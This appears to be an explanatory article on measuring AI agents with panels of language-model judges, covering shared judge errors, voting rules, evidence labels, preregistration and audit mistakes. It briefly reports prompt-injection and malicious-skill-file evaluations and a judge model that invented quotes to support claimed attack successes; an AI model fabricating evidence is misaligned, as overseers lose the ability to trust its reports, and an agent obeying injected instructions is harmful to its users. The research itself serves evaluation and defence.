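| What the measure compares | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
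| Right and wrong verdicts | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| How closely the votes match the spread of human opinion | 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| How varied the judges' deviations from human opinion are | 4.2 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 2.8 |

The top row uses the same formula as Kohli. The other two rows compare the panel with people drawn at random from the human annotators. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% another and 10% the third, a perfect panel would split its votes the same way. A random sample of $m$ people would estimate these shares with an average squared error proportional to $1/m$. The middle row gives the $m$ at which that error equals the panel's. The bottom row gives the number of people whose deviations would be as varied as the judges', but varied deviations can still produce an inaccurate average.

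The top row is the most relevant to A and B, where each attempt should have one correct label. Adding 23 judges to a panel of nine would therefore probably help very little. The 32 judges were also unanimously wrong on 38 of the MNLI items, when we would expect fewer than one if their errors were independent. Li and colleagues note that hard items could cause such clusters even if the judges had no other source of shared error.

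### Whether different developers help

The same study compared 2,000 random nine-judge panels with 2,000 panels that had at most one model from each developer. The diverse panels scored no better on the measure of variety for MNLI and about 2% better for the other two language tasks. However, a random panel of nine from this pool already includes models from about six developers on average, so the comparison provides little evidence about the gain from replacing a panel of closely related models with a diverse one.

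Kohli's data address that question more directly, though they include only two pairs of judges from the same developer. Those pairs had an average error correlation of about 0.44 on MNLI, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different developers. At these values, nine judges from one developer would be equivalent to 2.0 independent judges, and nine from different developers to 2.2. The three most correlated pairs were all from different developers, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60.

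More capable judges may share even more of their errors. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench. Each judge was 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth 1.4 independent judges. Some of that correlation could come from wrong reference labels. When Hossain and colleagues randomly flipped up to 10% of the reference labels for their main panel, the correlation hardly changed. But the judges in that panel were wrong on more than a third of items, so a few wrong labels would affect their correlation much less than that of judges who are wrong on about 8%.

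Mixing strong and weak judges made the panel's errors more independent than mixing developers did. The leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models. A panel of six leading and five small models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but because the small models made more mistakes, its majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

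Li and colleagues found that choosing judges individually could improve both variety and accuracy. They started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two with less accurate ones whose errors overlapped less. This increased variety by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. They chose and tested the panels on the same items, so the gains may be smaller on new items.

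### When a model agrees with itself

Some evaluators build a panel by asking one model several times. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) studied judges on four datasets, including LLMBar, which contains misleading pairs of answers. On LLMBar, repeated verdicts from Qwen3 models had error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, so five verdicts are equivalent to less than 1.05 independent ones. For MiniMax models, the correlations were 0.66 to 0.71, so five verdicts are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones.

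A single verdict from the smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time, a majority vote of three of its verdicts 47.5%, and a majority vote of five 48.2%. This is weaker evidence against juries than it seems, because Condorcet's argument for them assumes that each judge is right more than half the time. If the errors in this judge's verdicts had been independent, a majority of five would have been right only about 43% of the time.

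Across all the single-model juries, predictions that assumed independence had a median error of 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM, the general dataset. Allowing for correlation cut these errors to 0.8 and 0.4 points. The close fit shows that correlation accounts for the missing gains, but because Yang and colleagues estimated the correlation from the same votes, it doesn't show how well the formula would predict a new jury. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than independent judges would have. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting the error correlation alongside the number of judges.

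*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested, in a much larger experiment, whether an answer is more likely to be right when a model keeps repeating it. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course collected 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions by asking models from the GPT-4.1 family each question 50 times. The rank correlation between how often a model agreed with itself and whether its majority answer was correct was always positive, but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59.

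The full GPT-4.1 model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the science cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Its overall error rate was 52%, so keeping only the consistent answers hardly helped. In a smaller follow-up with Claude Sonnet 4.6, keeping only such answers cut the error rate from 37% to 20%.

*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026), a later analysis of Ding's data, notes that the data files don't record whether sampling settings differed between conditions. This makes the comparisons between models less certain. Ding did repeat the comparison between GPT-4.1 and its smaller version on 48 questions, this time recording the model versions, and GPT-4.1 was again more consistent but no more accurate.

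The models in this study answered questions rather than judging agents, and the main result concerns one model agreeing with itself. A small exploratory test compared models from different developers. On 15 of 46 science questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong, and on 10 of those they chose the same wrong option, compared with about five expected by chance. A few of the answer keys may be wrong, but otherwise these are shared mistakes of the kind that a panel can't reveal.

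### The case for vendor-diverse panels

Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed 13 public collections of requests for malicious code, which researchers use to test whether models refuse. None reported how well independent labelers agreed on its refusal labels. Young and Moody recommend that future collections:

- set their inclusion criteria in advance;
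- use judges from several vendors, with a rule such as three votes out of five;
- report Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two judges, with a 95% bootstrap interval.

They cite a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues in which a varied panel outperformed a single large judge and reduced the bias from models grading their own output. They describe their recommendations as a judgment about good practice and disclose that the example five-judge panel is their own.

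A panel is still useful to a developer who has no reference labels and so doesn't know which judge is best. In Kohli's MNLI test, the average judge was right on 67.5% of items and the panel on 72.0%. The best judge did about as well as the panel on MNLI and better on the other two tasks. A panel is also a sensible precaution if one judge favors B because the same company made both, since two other judges can outvote it.

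The reporting rule is less helpful because shared errors increase kappa. If judges are each wrong 10% of the time, on successes and failures alike, kappa is about 0.64 when their errors are independent and 0.82 when their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Readers could easily mistake the panel with more shared errors for the more reliable one. Young and Moody also criticize the lack of human labels for calibrating judges, which seems the more serious gap.

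*Code as a Weapon* (2026) replaced every judge from an earlier panel and argues that labels on which the old and new panels agree can't be an artifact of a shared judge. That is correct, but both panels could still make the same mistake.

### Which errors each voting rule lets through

A developer can accept the majority verdict, pass an attempt only if every judge passes it, or send disputed attempts to a person. The table shows the results for three judges that each misjudge 10% of successes and 10% of failures. The last column uses the beta-binomial model.

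| Rule | Result | Independent errors | Error correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Wrong labels | 2.8% | 8.8% |
| Unanimity to pass | Failures passed | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| | Successes failed | 27.1% | 17.4% |
| Disputes to a person | Attempts a person must read | 27.0% | 13.5% |
| | Wrong labels left, if the person is always right | 0.1% | 3.9% |

When judges share errors, the number of disputes halves, which makes the panel look better, but far more wrong labels pass without review. A low number of disputes therefore does not show that the labels are good.

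Requiring unanimity suits cases where a false pass would be especially harmful, but it lets any single judge block a pass. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of judges that look for faults in agents' work, one small model flagged 397 of 400 trajectories, so a panel that required its approval could pass at most three. In a three-judge majority vote, such a judge couldn't block a pass alone, but a trajectory would usually still need approval from both other judges.

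More elaborate rules for combining judges' votes have helped little. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and estimating their error patterns. The more stable of these methods closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the actual judges and independent ones. Hossain and colleagues propose using a small set of trusted labels to choose the voting rule for new data. On eight factuality datasets, their procedure selected an ordinary majority vote every time.

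Simple programs can catch some errors that a vote would miss. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) used three judges, which had to quote evidence from the transcript whenever they claimed an attack had succeeded. In early runs, one judge invented quotes for most of the successes it claimed. A program can check whether a quote appears in the transcript without another model's opinion. The study also automatically overturned any claimed success whose quotes were all refusals.

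### Checking the attempts that nobody disputes

Disagreement within a panel is still useful. Kohli's nine judges were wrong on 9.1% of the items where they all agreed and 36.9% of those where they disagreed. For A and B, disputes can point to unclear tasks, verdicts that change between runs and a lead that depends on one judge. But if people review only the disputed attempts, they will miss any error that all the judges share.

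The developer therefore needs reference labels for a random sample of the attempts on which the judges agree. For the three judges in the table, about 0.14% of unanimous verdicts would be wrong if their errors were independent, compared with 4.5% if the correlation between their errors were 0.5. If the developer checked 66 unanimous verdicts, each on a different task, the chance of finding at least one error would be 95% in the correlated case but only 9% in the independent case. Even one error would therefore be a good reason to doubt that the judges' errors are independent.

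Measuring the correlation precisely takes more labels. Kohli's estimate of the effective panel size settled after about 200 items, and the judges were wrong on about a third of them. With more accurate judges, the estimate would need a larger sample because there would be fewer errors to compare.

A paired audit of 80 tasks would provide 160 reference labels. At a correlation of 0.5, about 138 of them would be for attempts on which all three judges agree, so the developer wouldn't need to sample those attempts separately. The audit would also show whether the shared errors favor B.

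The developer should also combine the judges' verdicts on each attempt before testing B's lead. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly sampled 100 answer pairs and tested whether their ten main judges significantly preferred the better answers. On one part of RewardBench, 79% of samples gave a significant result when all 1,000 votes were treated as independent, but only 52% did when each answer pair was treated as one observation.

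## Labelling claims by the state of their evidence

A panel's support for B does not show whether B's lead would hold up against reference labels or extend beyond domain 1. If the developer publishes only "B is better than A", readers can't tell which checks the claim has passed and which nobody has run. Some researchers therefore label each claim with the state of its evidence.

They argue that an untested claim otherwise looks the same as a confirmed one, and that readers often can't check it later. In *What Does an Evaluation License?*, Qin and Tong (2026) tried to recompute past results for 124 evaluations in Inspect Evals, a community collection of AI tests. They found enough evidence for only 14 and gave the other 110 a STOP label with a reason. In the main review, which covered 103 of the 110, the most common reasons were files that did not tie the evidence to a particular past result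 (47), missing results for the systems under comparison (35) and missing judge records (9).

Many of these evaluations still had usable code. But rerunning it produces new evidence, which can't show what the original run found, so Qin and Tong leave the STOP label in place.

### Missing, unusable and inconclusive evidence

Keeping more records helps only if they are the ones a claim depends on. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, give an exact condition. Let $\tau$ be a complete run, $\phi_E(\tau)$ the records kept from it, and $c(\tau)$ the true value of the claim. The records are sufficient if, for all possible runs,

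$$\phi_E(\tau_1)=\phi_E(\tau_2)\;\Rightarrow\; c(\tau_1)=c(\tau_2).$$

Records are enough to check a claim only if two runs that leave the same records can't differ on it. Suppose the developer of B kept only the totals, 100 passes for A and 118 for B. These show that the judge passed B more often, but not whether the difference is significant. It would be significant with 18 tasks that only B passed and none that only A passed (p < 0.0001), but not with 100 that only B passed and 82 that only A passed (p ≈ 0.2).

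Zhu and Chang built a program that checks claims against experiment records and returns Pass, Invalid or Inconclusive. They applied it to 1,392 historical records of simulated hotel sales from six experiments. For each experiment, the program checked whether the seller's incentives worked as intended, whether the conditions differed only in the feature under test, whether the results were stable, and whether the accounts were complete. These four checks on six experiments produced 24 verdicts, of which 11 were Pass, 1 was Invalid and 12 were Inconclusive. The Invalid verdict was for an experiment that compared sellers with and without a guardrail but also gave the two groups different offer formats.

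Ten of the Inconclusive verdicts arose because the experiment's design had not specified what the check required, and the other two because the evidence was too weak. In one of those two, the estimated effect of the guardrail was 37.6, with an interval from −34.2 to 109.3. A label should include the reason for the verdict, because more data could settle that question, whereas an experiment that was never designed for a check usually needs a new design.

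*EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes a specification with seven labels, three of which mark failures of the evaluation rather than the agent. In one example, an evaluation of a credit-underwriting agent produced 243 claims about the agent's behavior, 49 of which received the label "evidence invalid". A jury of language models had decided all 49. The only support for 43 of them was a quote that appeared nowhere in the source, and the only support for the other 6 was the user's own message, which can't show what the agent did.

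Leaving such claims out of the score is reasonable, but readers need to know how many there were. Another 87 claims did not apply to the agent. It passed 93 of the 107 that were scored, or 87%. If the 49 claims that lacked valid evidence had come with it, the pass rate could have been anywhere from 60% to 91%.

The specification also sets strict conditions for calling a claim "proven". Code or a person must decide the claim, and the claim must cite evidence of the agent's own behavior. If that evidence shows only a narrower version of the behavior, the narrower version must also recur in every retest. A verdict from language models alone never qualifies, however many of them agree, so 400 judged labels could not prove that B is better. This is sensible because judges often share errors, but "proven" is misleading. Bousetouane acknowledges that it means only that a claim satisfied the rules,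 and that a false claim can do so. He is affiliated with the company that maintains the specification, and the company's software produced the example.

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) applies labels to judges. Its exact-copy test shows a judge two identical answers and counts any preference between them as an error. A separate test measures how often the judge picks the better of two different answers. A judge gets the label HOLD, and no result on either test, if responses are missing, its verdicts can't be matched to the answers, or more than 1% of its outputs are unreadable. One version of Devstral Small 2 got this label because it wrapped 211 of its 612 outputs in formatting that the instructions did not allow.

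HOLD is different from a complete but imprecise result. With one prompt, gpt-oss-120b preferred one of two identical answers in 2 of 102 cases (2%). The 95% upper bound was 6%, above the study's 5% limit, so Usami and colleagues call this judge "not certified". They stress that the result does not show a true error rate above 5%.

### What a plan adds

A developer who has already seen the results can choose the comparison that looks best, stop the evaluation at a convenient point or describe the results flatteringly. Preregistration prevents this by fixing the comparisons, tests and exclusions in advance.

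Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, also fix the wording. Their experiments test whether agents notice that information has changed during a task, such as the limit on an insurance claim. Before each experiment, they wrote a conclusion for every kind of result, and the outcome then determined which one they published. These are three of the outcomes:

- Gemini 3.1 Pro failed all ten insurance tasks without a reminder of the current policy and succeeded on five with one. The p-value was 0.0625, so the published conclusion is that the experiment did not show an effect, which is not evidence that there is none.
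- Claude Opus 5 succeeded on all ten tasks without the reminder. It had no room to improve, so they made no claim about the reminder's effect.
- An experiment with Claude Sonnet 5 on clinic bookings reached its deadline with only 21 of 51 runs complete. They drew no conclusion from it.

The plans also specified in advance how to treat runs in which the information never changed. The insurance experiments counted these as failures, while the clinic experiments replaced them.

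A plan reassures outsiders more when someone outside the team can verify its date. A developer can save the plan as a commit in a private code repository, as Li did for the study of coding-agent upgrades. This helps an honest team keep to its plan, but the team controls the repository and could change the dates or reveal only one of several plans. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, shows that the file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash, but not when they recorded it. Usami and colleagues froze parts of their work with hashes and state that this is not third-party preregistration.

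An independent service can supply the date by timestamping the hash. Zhu and Chang did this for a further experiment with 30 simulated sales. The service confirmed the plan five milliseconds before the program issued the first sale's ticket, and Zhu and Chang later anchored the timestamp in the Bitcoin blockchain. But one operator controlled the system that dated the tickets, so outsiders still can't be certain that no sales took place earlier. A timestamp also can't reveal whether a team registered several competing plans. A public registry that lists every plan would help reveal them. If an outside party released the tasks only after registration, the team couldn't run them early.

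Listing the runs in advance also makes missing ones visible. When Zhu and Chang withheld one of the 30 final records as a test, the verdict on completeness changed from Pass to Inconclusive. Without such a list, a developer could hide a bad result by deleting its record.

### Some results occur by chance

A plan also settles how many comparisons a developer makes. If 12 independent comparisons involve no true differences, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is

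$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 46\%.$$

Holm's method keeps the chance of any false positive in the set at 5% or less:

1. Sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Multiply the smallest by $m$, the next by $m-1$, and so on.
3. If an adjusted value is smaller than the one before it, raise it to match. Cap all values at 1.
4. Count a result as significant if its adjusted value is below 0.05.

Kadu and colleagues applied this to 12 tests from across their study. When Claude Sonnet 5 was shown the current insurance policy again, its success rate rose from 1 in 10 to 9 in 10. Eight tasks succeeded only with the policy on screen and none succeeded only without it, so the p-value is $2 \times (1/2)^8 = 0.0078$. In the clinic experiment, Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 2 of 16 tasks when prompted to check the location and on 15 of 16 when shown the new location. Thirteen tasks succeeded only when it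 was shown the location, and none succeeded only with the prompt.

| Comparison | Rank among 12 | p-value | Multiplied by | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, clinic booking | 1 | 0.000244 | 12 | 0.0029 |
| Sonnet 5, insurance claims | 3 | 0.0078 | 10 | 0.078 |

After correction across 12 tests, the Opus result remains significant but the Sonnet result does not. The Sonnet result would have stayed significant with a multiplier of 6 but not 7, so its status depends on which tests belong in the set. Kadu and colleagues chose the 12 tests only after they had the insurance results, and they present the adjustment as a sensitivity analysis. The fairest label for the Sonnet result is therefore "confirmed under its registered test, sensitive to correction across 12 tests".

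The p-value for A and B is almost the same, at 0.0079. If B was the best of seven new versions that the developer compared with A, the adjusted p-value would be 0.055. A reader who sees only the published comparison can't tell how many versions were compared.

Checks can also fail by chance. Suppose that B is better and that each of ten independent checks has a 90% chance of supporting the claim. All ten will support it only 35% of the time, so a rule that rejects any claim with a failed check would reject many true ones. Extra false positives come from letting the developer pick whichever comparison or check worked, not from requiring a claim to pass several checks. The developer should therefore report every planned check and how far each one moved the estimate.

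### A combined scheme for A and B

The scheme below combines ideas from these studies. It is a synthesis, not an established standard.

| State | Rule |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | The developer fixed the claim and its checks before seeing the results, and all of them support it after any correction for multiple tests. |
| Exploratory | The results suggest the claim, but no dated plan came before them. |
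| Sensitive to a named check | The main result supports the claim, but a reasonable change in the labels, tasks or analysis removes that support. |
| Contradicted | More trusted evidence supports the opposite claim. |
| Inconclusive | The evidence is complete but too imprecise to decide. |
| Not evaluable | The necessary records are missing or unusable. |
| Untested | Someone could run the check, but nobody has. |

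A claim can have more than one of these labels, because whether the developer planned it is a separate matter from how it fares in each check. Suppose that the developer of B had no dated plan. The checks then allow the following statements:

| Check | Result | State | Wording it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original comparison | 9-point lead, p = 0.008 | Exploratory | "Our judge passed B more often than A on these 200 tasks." |
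| Resampling tasks | Interval of about 3 to 15 points | Exploratory | "The judge would probably favor B on similar tasks too." |
| Flip count | 4 wrong labels remove significance | Sensitive to label errors | "A few errors in B's favor could explain the statistical significance." |
| Blind audit | 6-point lead, interval −0.3 to 12.3 | Sensitive to relabeling | "B also led under blind judges, but the interval included zero." |
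| Removing domain 1 | 2.7-point lead, interval −3.7 to 9.1 | Sensitive to domain 1 | "Most of B's lead came from domain 1." |
| Reference labels for both agents | None | Untested | "We don't yet know whether B truly succeeds more often." |

None of these results allows the developer to write "B is better than A" without qualification. If a paired audit put A ahead and its interval excluded zero, the claim would be contradicted, and the developer should withdraw it. If the interval included zero, the audit would be inconclusive. If the developer had deleted the trajectories and nothing else recorded the outcomes, the claim would not be evaluable. Missing evidence should block the claim just as a failed check does, because otherwise developers would have an incentive to discard records.

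The claim most likely to be confirmed is a narrower one, that B succeeds more often than A on tasks from domain 1. The developer could register that claim, then collect new tasks from the domain and obtain reference labels for both agents. If B's true lead there is 20 points and the agents still differ on 36% of tasks, about 70 new tasks would give an 80% chance of a significant result.

### Whether labels hide too much

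Critics object that a label can hide how strong the evidence is. In the study by Usami and colleagues, a judge passed the test that used different answers if the lower bound on its success rate was at least 0.75. With a strict prompt, the lower bound was 0.745 for one judge and 0.539 for another. Both failed, although the first missed the threshold by only 0.005.

A judge can also pass overall while doing badly on one kind of task. In a larger test with 485 tasks, one judge met both overall limits with the strict prompt, but on tasks that required precise instruction-following, it chose the better answer in only 58 of 154 comparisons (38%). The simplest remedy is to publish the estimate and interval beside each label, along with the results for important groups of tasks.

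A single label can also cover several claims that need different labels. Qin and Tong examined results from AgentDojo, which tests whether agents resist malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. They calculated the attack success rate in five ways, two they accepted for their main analysis and three they considered debatable. Claude 3.5 had the lowest rate under all five. Gemini 2.0 did better than GPT-4o-mini under both accepted methods, but worse under two of the debatable ones. Labelling the whole ranking "not robust" would hide the stable result that Claude came first.

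The thresholds are also arbitrary. Nothing important changes when a p-value moves from 0.049 to 0.051. Fixing the threshold in advance stops the developer from moving it to suit the result, but it doesn't make the threshold right for every reader. A company that needs B to be 5 points better may need a different threshold from one that only needs B to be no worse.

Publishing item-level data lets readers apply their own thresholds. For each attempt, including failed and missing ones, the developer should release the task, its domain and template, the agent, the judge's raw verdict, the final label and any reference label. Readers could then resample the tasks, count label flips or remove a domain. A new blind audit would also need the trajectories, which may contain private information. Zhu and Chang encrypt the private records so that only an auditor can open them.

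Labels also need rules that outsiders can apply. Zhu and Chang gave their written rules to a language model and asked it to predict the program's verdicts on 11 test cases, and it got 3 right. This is weak evidence, because they had changed the procedure after a first attempt failed, and a single model may have misread the rules. Still, anyone who adopts a labeling scheme could easily run the same test with a few colleagues.

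### When an audit creates its own result

The most serious objection is that an error in the audit can produce the wrong label. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, encountered this while checking five safety benchmarks with two models. They edited the questions and measured whether the scores changed as expected. They describe five kinds of failure, all of which could also occur in an audit of A and B:

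| Failure | What happened in their audit | What could happen with A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A change has no effect | A program relabeled the answer options, but the scorer never received the new labels. | A script removes the agents' names from a copy, but the judges read the originals. |
| The program can't read the answers | It read only 44% of one model's answers on a benchmark and marked the rest wrong. | Unreadable verdicts count as failures for B. |
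| The scoring doesn't fit the benchmark | A score of 99% looked like fairness but meant that the model nearly always preferred the stereotype. | The judges enforce a requirement that the task doesn't have. |
| The resampling breaks up pairs | It drew the original and edited questions separately. | The bootstrap draws different tasks for A and B. |
| One number has two meanings | An unchanged score could mean a faulty benchmark or a fair model. | Unchanged labels could mean correct labels or a repeated mistake. |

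They introduced one of the scoring errors while fixing another fault. The new scorer compared the probabilities of two words but used only the model's 50 most likely words. When neither word was among them, it always chose the same answer, so two kinds of edit appeared to have exactly zero effect. They found the mistake only by inspecting the scorer's raw output.

They then used a fixed sequence of rules to label the ten combinations of model and benchmark. Three were ineligible, three had an unvalidated scorer, two failed a numerical check and two were exploratory. None could have been confirmed, because two of the six required checks were not yet fully in place. As they point out, the lack of confirmed results reflects their procedure and is not a finding about the benchmarks. The study is a single case, so it shows that these failures happen but not how often.

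*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), which covers models that read images and text, checked its own methods against the five failures on this list. It also reports that a bug copied reference answers into the models' answers and cut the number of unanimous conflicts detected from 134 to 12. The lower count would have made the benchmarks look much cleaner than they were.

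An auditor can look for such problems by planting known errors. Kadu and colleagues tested their own checking software on altered records of agent runs. It accepted none of 26 corrupted records as clean when GPT-6 specified the errors and the researchers inserted them. When a Gemini agent both designed and inserted the errors, the software caught 25 of 39, accepted 12 as clean and gave no verdict on 2. It also rejected 3 of 16 valid records. The researchers dispute 19 of the Gemini agent's expected verdicts but still report the original count. The difference between 0 of 26 and 12 of 39 suggests that someone other than the auditor should plant the errors.

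For A and B, an outside colleague could mix 20 attempts with known outcomes, ten from each agent, into the blind audit. If the judges passed several of the known failures, the developer would have to correct the audit before using it to label the claim. Li and colleagues also recommend publishing a log of every error, including how someone found it, whether a repair introduced it, and the headline result before and after the fix. Readers could then see whether the developer looked equally hard for errors that helped B and errors that hurt it.
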